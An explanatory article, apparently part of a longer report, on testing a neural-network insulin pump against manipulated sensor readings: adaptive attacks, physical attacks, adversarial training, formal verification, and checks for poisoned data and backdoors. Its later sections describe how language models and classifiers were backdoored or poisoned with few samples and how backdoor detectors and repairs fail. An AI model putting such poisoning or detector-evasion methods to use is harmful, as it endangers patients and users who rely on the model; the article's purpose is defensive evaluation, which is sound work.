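The *ROAST* study trained detectors mainly on data from patients whose readings were harder to manipulate. Compared with training on data from all patients, this raised the share of manipulated inputs that the detectors caught by an average of 16.2% for attackers with limited knowledge and 3.93% for attackers who knew the prediction model. But Elnawawy and colleagues assumed that neither kind of attacker knew about the detector or tried to avoid it. The pump's manufacturer couldn't rely on that assumption, because anyone can buy a pump and study it.

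*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) tested a defence against attackers who didn't know about it and attackers who did. The defence distorts the scores that a model returns, which misdirects attackers who search by queries. The defended model kept an accuracy of 81.36% against ordinary attacks, but this fell to 57.31% when attackers knew about the distortion and reversed their search. The researchers then changed the shape of the distortion and reported about 76% against the adaptive attacks, but those attacks exploited the original distortion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that after a defence changes, an adaptive attack has to use knowledge of the new version. The 76% therefore doesn't show how well the revised defence would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

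An evaluator should be especially careful when a developer says that no adaptive attack is possible. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026) presents a detector for medical images that slightly disrupts each image and checks how much the model's prediction changes. It lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. The obvious adaptive attack to try would be to look for an altered image that the model misreads both before and after the disruption.

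Such inputs exist in at least one other field. Han and colleagues added random noise to their altered ECGs and smoothed the result. They could still produce misclassified recordings for 87.6% of the cases they had attacked successfully. This doesn't show that a detector for a different kind of data fails, but it is a reason to ask who tried to beat the detector, how, and for how long.

There are reasonable arguments against always assuming that attackers know this much. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* argues that real attackers need extra queries to discover a defence. Dietrich and McShannon tested three defences without adapting their attacks, because a hospital might add a defence without an attacker knowing. The best of the three recovered about 36% of the accuracy lost to the tailored attack. This is a fair estimate for an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, but they acknowledge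 that one who adapts to it could do better.

Secrecy is a poor defence for a product that will be on sale for years. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns attacks on language models, accepts non-adaptive tests as a baseline but warns that they often miss what a well-resourced attacker would do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences it examined, including many that had originally reported almost no successful attacks. The pump's testers should run the non-adaptive attack first, because it takes little effort and the pump may fail it, making further testing unnecessary. The pump should pass only if it also withstands the adaptive attack.

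### Tests through a physical sensor

An attack that works on a data file may fail in the physical world. For example, a car's camera records a sign from many distances and angles, in changing light, over many frames. An attacker has to alter the sign in a way that works under all these conditions.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras by where the attacker makes the change. Attackers can alter the scene, for example by putting a patch on a sign, which affects every car that passes. They can also shine light at one car's camera, or put a sticker or scratch on its lens, which affects only that car. This matters for testing because inspecting road signs does not detect a scratched lens.

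*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's perception system during real driving. The researchers had no access to the model's internals. They varied the images at random while searching for changes that would fool the system, which helps to find changes that still work under different viewing conditions.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a later and broader study, tested published attacks on several commercial systems. Some attacks worked 100% of the time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the location of a sign once they have detected it. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign from such a system may have to fool the camera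 in every frame, because the car will store the sign after a single correct detection. A single wrong detection may also be enough to create a false sign.

The pump has a similar advantage, because one correct prediction is enough to suspend insulin. If an attacker had a 90% chance of fooling the model on each prediction, and the chances were independent, the attacker would succeed six times in a row only 53% of the time. But successive predictions use mostly the same readings, so the real figure could be much higher. The testers have to measure it by replaying whole nights.

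*Beyond Crash* (2026) likewise argues that vehicle tests should judge where the car ends up as well as what it recognises in single frames. It studies attacks in which another vehicle gradually leads a self-driving car off its route, and includes physical trials with a small model car. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides a cheaper alternative for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This benchmark, which is separate from MITRE's database of the same name, simulates attackers who add or remove points in recordings of real drives. Simulation lets a manufacturer test many situations, but the results depend on whether the simulated interference matches what real equipment can do.

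### What an attacker could do to the pump's readings

A laboratory can answer that question for the pump. Testers put the sensor in a solution with a known glucose concentration, apply interference, and measure how far the reading moves, in which direction, and how precisely they can control it. Elnawawy and colleagues cite evidence that radiation from mobile phones can make home glucose meters less accurate, which gives some reason to expect an effect. But making 12 readings follow a calculated pattern would take far more control than making a meter less accurate.

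If interference can only push readings upwards, and nobody can control the size of the push to within 5 mg/dL, an attacker can't deliver most of the patterns that PGD finds. The testers should then report two results. One covers every pattern within 10 mg/dL, as the criterion requires, and the other covers only the patterns they managed to produce. The difference between them shows how much the pump's safety depends on the limits of today's equipment.

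Forged messages from the sensor fall under the separate criterion based on testers' effort. Venugopalan and colleagues describe a more unusual attack, in which someone serves the patient food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate. The sensor's readings are accurate because the patient's glucose really has changed, so no check on the sensor or its messages would help. However, the attacker would have little control over the exact readings.

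To change individual pixels in a medical scan, an attacker generally needs access to the image after the scan, perhaps through a hospital's archive or network. Tiny changes may then be enough to make the model inaccurate. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites experiments in which changes of at most 0.004 per pixel reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans and 6.4% on MRI scans. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about one shade in 256, far too small for a radiologist to notice.

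### Why 81% is an upper bound

Suppose the testers attack the pump on 1,000 recorded lows. Without an attack, it catches 950 of them. PGD makes it miss 50 of those, and a search by queries makes it miss 120, including 30 that PGD had already broken. Together the attacks break

50 + 120 − 30 = 140

lows. The pump still catches 810 under either attack, or 81% of the original 1,000.

Reporting the attacks separately would give 90% for PGD and 83% for the queries, and averaging them would give 86.5%. All three figures overstate the device's resilience, because an attacker will use whichever method works on a given patient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore suggests scoring each input by the most damaging attack on it.

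Even 81% is only an upper bound on the pump's robustness for these recordings. The pump is robust on a given low only if it detects that low under every possible change within the budget, and the testers have tried only the changes that two searches found. A third attack could make the pump miss some of the remaining 810 lows, but it couldn't undo any of the 140 misses already found. The true figure might be 80% or 30%, and only a proof could establish a minimum.

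The results suggest that there are more failures to find. The query search broke more lows than PGD did, even though PGD used full knowledge of the model. The table lists this as a warning sign. The query search also found 90 failures that PGD missed. The testers should fix the PGD search and run both searches again before anyone quotes the 81%.

They don't need to do so to reject this version of the pump. The criterion counts only lows that the pump would have caught without the attack, so the measured failure rate is 140 out of 950, or 14.7%, against a limit of 0.1%. A weak attack can only make the measured rate too low, provided that the testers kept within the budget and replayed the recordings correctly.

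### Training on attacks, and what it costs

The manufacturer's engineers now have to improve the model. The most direct method is adversarial training on manipulated examples, which the FDA's draft suggests. Formally, the engineers look for parameters θ that minimise

(1/*N*) Σ max *L*(*f*θ(*x*′ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where the maximum is over all changes to example *i* within the budget. In practice they estimate the maximum with a search such as PGD, so a weak search gives weak training as well as a weak test.

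This can make ordinary predictions worse because patients with similar readings sometimes need different predictions. Suppose two patients' readings over the past hour never differ by more than 20 mg/dL, but one patient is about to have a low and the other is about to level off at 80. An attacker who can shift each reading by up to 10 mg/dL can turn both series into the same one, halfway between them. The model can make only one prediction for that series, so it will be wrong for one of the patients. Engineers can make the pump suspend insulin in such cases, which causes false alarms, or let it continue, which misses lows. More training can't remove this conflict, but more information, such as recent meals and insulin doses, might.

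A device that suspended insulin all the time would pass the evasion test. Testers therefore need to report false alarms and misses on unmanipulated inputs alongside the results under attack.

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance and often reduces accuracy. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, likewise warn that retraining a model to remove a weakness may make it worse on normal inputs. In the chest X-ray experiments by Pal and colleagues, adversarial training helped only partly. When three quarters of the training samples were adversarial, the score under the redrawing attack rose from 0.444 to 0.536, still far below the 0.799 that the classifier achieved on clean images.

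*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of CT scans, reports much better results. Adversarial training cut the success rate of the study's strongest attack from about 50% to 7% for detecting objects, and to 13% when the model also had to locate them, with no loss of ordinary performance. But the model was looking for faint objects in a phantom, a manufactured stand-in for a patient. Real patients vary far more, so their scans may contain more of the borderline cases in which robustness and accuracy conflict. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) concentrates its adversarial training on such cases, using heart recordings close to the boundary between two diagnoses.

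For the pump, suppose retraining raises the number of lows caught under both attacks from 810 to 880, but lowers the number caught without an attack from 950 to 930. If attackers target a share *q* of all lows, the new model catches more of them overall only when

70*q* > 20(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* has to exceed 22%. Hardly any patient will face attacks that often, so on this count the retrained pump would leave most patients worse off. The calculation treats all missed lows as equal and ignores the possibility of an attack on thousands of people at once, which might justify some loss. Still, it strengthens the case for the separate limit on ordinary misses and for the fixed cap on insulin.

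If the manufacturer adopts the retrained model, the 140 altered recordings that caused the old one to fail are a useful first check. They can't replace a new search for inputs that cause failures, because the retrained model has its own gradients and weak points. Han and colleagues warn that training on known attacks won't protect a model against methods not yet invented.

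## Proving limits on what a manipulated input can do

The pump still caught 810 of 1,000 recorded lows under the attack searches, but that count is only an upper bound on its robustness. A proof can give a lower bound because it covers every change within the attack budget, including changes nobody has thought to try.

Suppose the testers can prove, for each of 700 of the 1,000 lows, that no permitted change would hide it. The pump's true robustness on these recordings then lies between 70% and 81%. The pump still catches another 110 lows, but the testers haven't proved whether a permitted change could hide them.

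A program that attempts such proofs is called a verifier. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample (here, altered readings that cause the failure) or no conclusion. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually leave some cases inconclusive. They are sound (whatever they prove is true) but incomplete (they fail to prove some things that are true).

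The pump's criterion depends only on whether insulin is still flowing when a low begins, so the testers need a proof only for the last window before each low. If the pump suspends insulin on that window under every permitted change, nothing the attacker did to the earlier predictions affects the result.

### Passing ranges through the network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds a constant and, in many networks, replaces a negative result with zero. In interval bound propagation, the verifier gives the first layer a range for each reading instead of a single number. To find a neuron's lowest possible result, the verifier uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the highest result. The ranges from one layer feed the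 next, until the verifier has a range for the final output. If that whole range is above the threshold, no permitted change can stop the pump from suspending insulin.

Take a toy network with only two readings, 90 mg/dL five minutes ago and 80 now. One neuron measures the fall, which is 10. Another measures how far the average is below 100, which is 15. The network adds them to get 25, and the pump suspends insulin if the total is at least 14. Now let an attacker shift each reading by up to 4 mg/dL:

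| Quantity | True value | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier reading | 90 | 86 to 94 |
| Latest reading | 80 | 76 to 84 |
| Fall | 10 | 2 to 18 |
| Distance of the average below 100 | 15 | 11 to 19 |
| Total | 25 | 13 to 37 |

The bottom of the last range is below 14, so the verifier can't prove that the pump will suspend. But no attack actually works, because the lowest total an attacker can reach is 17. The range goes lower than that because it combines the smallest fall, which needs an earlier reading of 86, with the smallest distance below 100, which needs the same reading to be 94.

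One remedy is to split the range of the earlier reading. The same method then gives a total of at least 15 when that reading is between 86 and 90, and at least 17 when it is between 90 and 94. Both are above 14, which completes the proof. Verifiers repeat such splits many times, a method called branch and bound, which can produce an enormous number of pieces. Another remedy is to replace plain ranges with zonotopes, shapes that record how values depend on one another, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains. In the toy network, a zonotope would give the exact minimum of 17.

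### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing runs the model many times and doesn't rely on knowing how it works internally. The pump's software would make many copies of the 12 readings and add random noise to each reading in each copy, drawing the noise independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model would decide whether to suspend insulin for each copy, and the pump would follow the majority decision.

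Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much an attacker can change the input without changing the majority. For two possible decisions, the safe radius is

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *p* is a lower confidence bound on the winning decision's share of the vote. The testers need a bound because they see only a sample of the possible noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share *p* of the bell curve below it. It is 0 for a tied vote and 2.326 for a share of 99%. The guarantee covers any set of shifts δ₁ to δ₁₂ for which

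√(δ₁² + … + δ₁₂²) < *R*

The left-hand side is the length of the alteration. Altering the readings moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the noise is large compared with the shift, the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case, a model whose boundary between the two decisions runs straight across the direction of the shift. Even then, the winning decision keeps a share of at least

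Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − length/σ)

This stays above one half as long as the length is less than *R*. The argument assumes nothing about how the model works inside.

For the pump, let the noise be 10 mg/dL and *p* be 0.99 in favour of suspending. Then

*R* = 10 × 2.326 = 23.3 mg/dL

This limit applies to the 12 readings together. If the attacker shifts every reading by the same amount *d*, the length is *d*√12, so the guarantee covers shifts of up to

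23.3 / √12 = 6.7 mg/dL per reading

The shifts may go up or down in any pattern. If an attacker instead changed only the latest three readings, by up to 13.4 mg/dL each, the majority vote would still be to suspend. The result holds for every such attack on this window, whatever method the attacker uses to search for one.

This guarantee doesn't rule out the attack in the pump's criterion. Shifting all 12 readings by 10 mg/dL is a change of length 34.6, well outside the radius. Raising the noise to 15 mg/dL would extend the radius to 34.9 if *p* stayed at 0.99, but that much noise could hide a real fall in glucose. Alternatively, the testers could keep the noise at 10 mg/dL and show that *p* is above 0.99973. Showing this with 99.9% confidence takes about 26,000 noisy copies, by the same formula as for clean tests, and the model must output "suspend" for every copy.

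Even 99.9% confidence is too low, because it allows one wrong guarantee in 1,000, which equals the criterion's entire limit on failures. Reducing the chance of a wrong guarantee to one in a million takes about 52,000 unanimous copies. At one millisecond per copy, that is 52 seconds per window, which is manageable on a test bench. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls computing time the method's main weakness, but this affects a small model that makes one prediction every five minutes less than most.

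The guarantee applies to the voting system, not the original model, so the pump has to run the vote every five minutes. It can use fewer copies than the testers did, but then some votes will be too close to call. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on photographs, this happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also push the vote towards a tie. If the pump suspends insulin whenever the vote is too close to call, this attack can't hide a low that the guarantee covers, though it could stop insulin unnecessarily.

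Researchers have tried smoothing on inputs much like the pump's, including time series in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) and gas-sensor signals in *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026). The standard version limits the combined length of the shifts, whereas the pump's criterion limits the shift in each reading separately. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants for other kinds of limits. For a model as small as the pump's, passing ranges through the network is probably better because it can use the limit of 10 mg/dL per reading directly.

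### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which verifiers face the same tasks on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines a more precise form of range propagation with branch and bound. These are some of its results:

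| Networks | Parameters in each | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object recognition from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
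| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, although some allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound, and the people who set the tasks had removed the easy ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. That result needs checking, because ACT received ten penalties on other tasks and this set contains few counterexamples that could expose a false proof.

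Such limits are even harder to prove for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but only for the attention component of its first two layers.

The pump is one of the easier cases. Its model has 12 inputs and could be about as small as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and advise pilots when to turn. Checking some ACAS Xu properties originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. The networks Collins Aerospace supplied for aircraft parts are an even closer match to the pump's model because they read sensor measurements over a window of time. In their robustness tasks, between 2 and 16 input values changed by 5% to 40%.

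The results for cars are mixed. Of 50 tasks for adaptive cruise control, the winner proved 34 and found counterexamples for the other 16. It proved none of the tasks for traffic signs. Two of the three traffic-sign networks recognised more than 95% of German signs correctly, but small changes to the pixels could still easily mislead them.

Two other tools found 17 counterexamples in the cruise control tasks, and at least one of these counterexamples contradicts a proof by the winner. This is probably due to rounding, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. The competition also accepts counterexamples that miss a true violation by up to 0.0001, but doesn't count them against a proof. The pump's testers can guard against this by proving that the output stays above the threshold τ by at least a small margin.

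Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track, NeuralSAT came fourth and received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner received one. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that an attacker could exploit errors in earlier certification programs, so they wrote a new one and proved it correct. A pump manufacturer should at least use two independent verifiers and replay any counterexamples on the pump's real software.

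### A proof about a drug dose

The most relevant medical example concerns vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much builds up in the blood. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose a dose every 12 hours and proved that the drug's concentration would not exceed a safe limit, however long treatment lasted.

The proof had two parts. A verifier checked that the network never chooses a dose whose peak, added to the drug already in the blood, would exceed the limit. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, then confirmed that this rule keeps the patient below the limit after any number of doses. The second part was needed because a proof about a single output doesn't cover repeated decisions by itself.

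The proof covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, and it treats the body as a single well-mixed container. The network was trained on synthetic data. The proof also assumes that the network receives the true concentration. It would not cover an attack that falsified that measurement, just as GlucOS does not protect against false glucose readings.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers

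ISO/IEC published the standard in August 2023 to help developers choose and use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. Developers describe the network precisely, express the requirement mathematically, and then apply a method such as range propagation. The standard covers design, testing, deployment and monitoring in use.

It describes four kinds of property. Stability, which the pump's criterion requires, is whether the output stays the same when inputs vary within a stated set. Sensitivity is how much the output varies, relevance is how much each input matters compared with the others, and reachability is whether the system can get into a particular state.

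The standard also distinguishes local properties, which cover inputs close to one recorded input, from global properties, which cover every possible input. Local properties are easier to write, but proving one for one patient's data doesn't prove it for another's. Global properties are practical when the inputs have a clear physical meaning, as glucose readings do. The pump's manufacturer could try to prove that the model always suspends insulin when the last three readings are below 80 mg/dL and falling. The manufacturer would still have to justify that rule and the 10 mg/dL in the criterion, because the proof method can't determine what the limits should be.

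### Whether small bounds are worth proving

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness may offer more "security theater" than security. A certificate shows how much an input would have to change to alter the model's decision. It doesn't show that the decision is right, or that nobody has already altered the input. Suppose an attacker replaces falling glucose readings with a steady 120 mg/dL. The pump keeps delivering insulin, and a verifier could correctly certify that small changes to the input wouldn't alter that decision.

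This is a good reason not to use certificates to detect attacks while the pump is in use. The problem matters less before release, because testers work from recordings in which they know when the patient's glucose fell. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate measures the distance to an attack when the true answer is known.

Critics also object that certificates cover only the stated kind of change. This is a serious problem for cameras. Some tasks in the moving-camera set allowed a movement of only a hundredth of a millimetre. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on photographs, one guarantee covered changes equivalent to altering 1,000 pixels by 8 levels out of 255. A sticker on a stop sign could easily change the image far more. With that guarantee, the model was correct and certified for 37% of images, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only 57%.

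*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) responds that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, and that proofs end the cycle of new attacks defeating each new defence. The case for proofs is stronger for the pump, because its testers can measure how far interference can shift a sensor reading in the same units as the proof. If bench tests show that interference can shift a reading by at most 6 mg/dL, the smoothed pump's limit of 6.7 mg/dL covers that interference on every certified window. If interference always shifts all 12 readings equally, the verifier has one unknown instead of 12 and could probably prove a much larger limit.

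The 6 mg/dL bound would still come from measurement, and better equipment might exceed it. The evaluator should therefore record it as an assumption and repeat the bench tests when new interference methods appear. No such bound covers forged messages, because they can contain any number. The proof also applies only to the exact model and threshold that the verifier checked.

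## Checking training data and model files for tampering and leaks

A proof about one of the pump's recorded lows holds even if someone has planted a backdoor in the model, because it covers every change within the limit. But a backdoor's trigger may look nothing like the recorded windows, in which case no proof covers it.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss it too. Suppose the trigger is a run of glucose readings that occurs in one window per million. The chance that a random test of 5,000 windows contains it is only

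1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Even then, the testers would see one wrong prediction in 5,000, which would look like an ordinary error. An attacker who can forge readings can send the trigger to the pump on any night, without waiting for it to occur naturally.

Poisoning without a trigger can also get past accuracy tests. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens (words or parts of words) with false medical information. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. One version of the attack used 2,000 fake articles about vaccines and increased harmful content by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

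Alber and colleagues then compared the models' answers with a database of known medical relationships. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though, judging by their figures, about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The pump's evaluators have no database that can show whether a patient's glucose is about to fall, so they have to examine how the manufacturer made the model.

### Where the data and models came from

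Evaluators first trace the origin of every dataset and every pretrained model, which is a model that someone else trained and the manufacturer adapts. They ask who recorded the data, who labelled it, and who could have changed it since. For a pretrained model, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends stating which dataset it was trained on and how the manufacturer obtained the model.

Tracing where data came from can reveal, for example, 400 glucose recordings that nobody can account for, but it can't show that a known supplier's recordings are sound. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes it as impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

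A manufacturer that traces only its largest suppliers is assuming that a few bad records would have little effect among millions of good ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

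Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

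The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for glucose recordings, which are a different kind of data and are used to train a far smaller model. But the experiment is a good reason to check even a supplier that provides only 1% of the data.

### What a hash can show

Smith and Ingram recommend using a hash or a digital signature to check that a pretrained model is authentic. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change the hash. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file.

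The pump's manufacturer should record a hash of each dataset when it arrives and check the hash again before training. It should also compare the hash of the model that the testers examined with that of the copy inside the finished pump. The FDA wants applicants to describe any differences between the tested and released versions, and this comparison shows whether the model has changed.

Checking a model file's hash is most effective against someone who edits a finished model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts in a language model by changing 1.1% of its parameters, while preserving its performance on other medical tasks. An accuracy test could easily miss such a change, but comparing the file's hash with one recorded beforehand would reveal it. The manufacturer has to store its hashes somewhere the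 attacker can't edit.

A hash does not reveal data that were bad when first recorded. If someone interfered with the sensors during a clinical study, the recordings were wrong before anyone calculated a hash, and every later check will confirm that they haven't changed.

Hashes also stop being useful when the manufacturer converts the model for the pump's small processor, because the converted file has a new hash that can't be matched to the original's. Conversion often includes quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, for instance as an 8-bit whole number. Smith and Ingram cite research in which attackers designed a model so that quantisation triggered the hidden behaviour. The converted version could therefore be dangerous even if the original passed every test, so the testers need to attack the converted version.

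An outside model file may contain malicious code, so the first person to open it should use an isolated computer with the software's safe-loading option switched on. Even that may not be enough. Smith and Ingram warn that some up-to-date libraries still run old, vulnerable code when they load a file in an older format.

### Looking for odd records

The next check is for records that look wrong, such as impossible readings, duplicates or a clinic whose patients never have low glucose. The pump's engineers can also use a program to recalculate every label, because the recordings include the half hour that each label describes. This would catch an attacker who relabelled dangerous nights as safe. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to alter the glucose readings themselves, which is harder to do convincingly.

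Reese and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on image classifiers in which no single poisoned example looks suspicious. The FDA's draft suggests using anomaly detection against poisoning but doesn't specify how much poisoning it should catch.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data can be almost harmless until someone adds clean data. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of whole numbers, so the answers contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these examples, never answered in German. After they added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

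They found a related effect in an image classifier, which is closer to the kind of model in most devices. They put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. After training, the patch made the classifier misread only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, spreading the backdoor to digits that nobody had poisoned. The patch almost always worked on digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean data, so a tester who knew about the patch could have found the backdoor in both cases.

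The likely explanation is that, in the poisoned data alone, the trigger always appears together with the task, such as writing lists of numbers. Training then links the new behaviour mainly to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, and slightly different letters from theirs, the share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

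*L* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*P* + *b*/(*a* + *qN*))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *b* represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set *a* to 50 and *b* to 1,500 to illustrate the effect. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Because the constants were chosen for illustration, the similarity to the measured 72% isn't independent evidence.

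The pump's manufacturer could therefore approve data that creates a backdoor once combined if it tests each clinic's recordings by training a separate model on them, so it should test the model trained on the full mixture. The poisoned data also need a feature that distinguishes them from the rest. When the researchers removed the names from the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine versions they tried. For the pump, this feature could be as ordinary as one clinic's sensors rounding their readings differently. Putting all the recordings into the same format before mixing them might help, but Clarke and colleagues, who propose this kind of defence, have not tested it.

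### Retraining without the suspect data

If one clinic's recordings look doubtful, engineers can retrain the model from scratch without them and compare the two versions. They should train several models of each version, because even models trained on the same data can differ by chance. If the models trained without the clinic's recordings consistently catch more lows, those recordings were probably doing harm, because of either an attack or poor quality.

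Even if the versions perform equally well, the clinic's data could still contain a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the test. Retraining is better for removing a backdoor than for finding one, and it works only if the engineers remove enough of the poisoned records. Removing the doubtful clinic's data could also leave too few recordings of some patients, such as children, if that clinic supplied most of them.

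Continuing to train the old model on clean data is a weaker remedy. When Souly and colleagues tried this on a model that switched from English to German after a trigger, the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

### Scanning the finished model

Testers can also examine the finished model for signs of a backdoor. In TrojAI, NIST and its partners tested how well this works by building collections of clean and backdoored models and challenging research teams to tell them apart.

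Some of the teams' programs looked for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. Reese and colleagues report that this is fast and works best on small models, if the program has known examples to learn from. Other programs used trigger inversion, working backwards to find an input pattern that causes the wrong output. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, though it takes far more computing.

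Either method could suit a model as small as the pump's. The manufacturer could train a few hundred similar models on trusted data and plant backdoors in half of them for comparison. For trigger inversion, testers would search for one pattern of shifts that makes the model miss many different lows. Most models probably have such a pattern, so testers would look for one that is much smaller or more effective than those in the trusted models.

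The programme scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. On models that detect malicious PDF files, one method scored up to 0.99. In a round on large language models, four teams scored 1.

All the backdoors in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result matters for the pump because an attacker who can try every night can use a backdoor that works only some of the time.

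Scans also find faults that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut as they would a deliberate backdoor. The pump's manufacturer would need to fix a dangerous shortcut even if it arose by accident.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. These are results for three repair methods from a TrojAI round on image classifiers:

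| Repair method | Attacks that still worked | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting some of the model's connections | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's internal signals | 7% | 96% | 98% |

The first method seriously damaged clean models. The best one was trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and still left 7% of attacks working. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The pump's model is small and takes little compute to train, so it would be safer to discard it and train a new one on trusted data.

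### Planting known faults

The manufacturer can measure how well its checks work by planting faults. Suppose a separate team plants backdoors in 20 copies of the pump's training data or model file and mixes them with 20 clean copies, without telling the inspectors which are which. If the inspectors find 17 of the 20 backdoors, the checks caught 85%. Without the clean copies, inspectors who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

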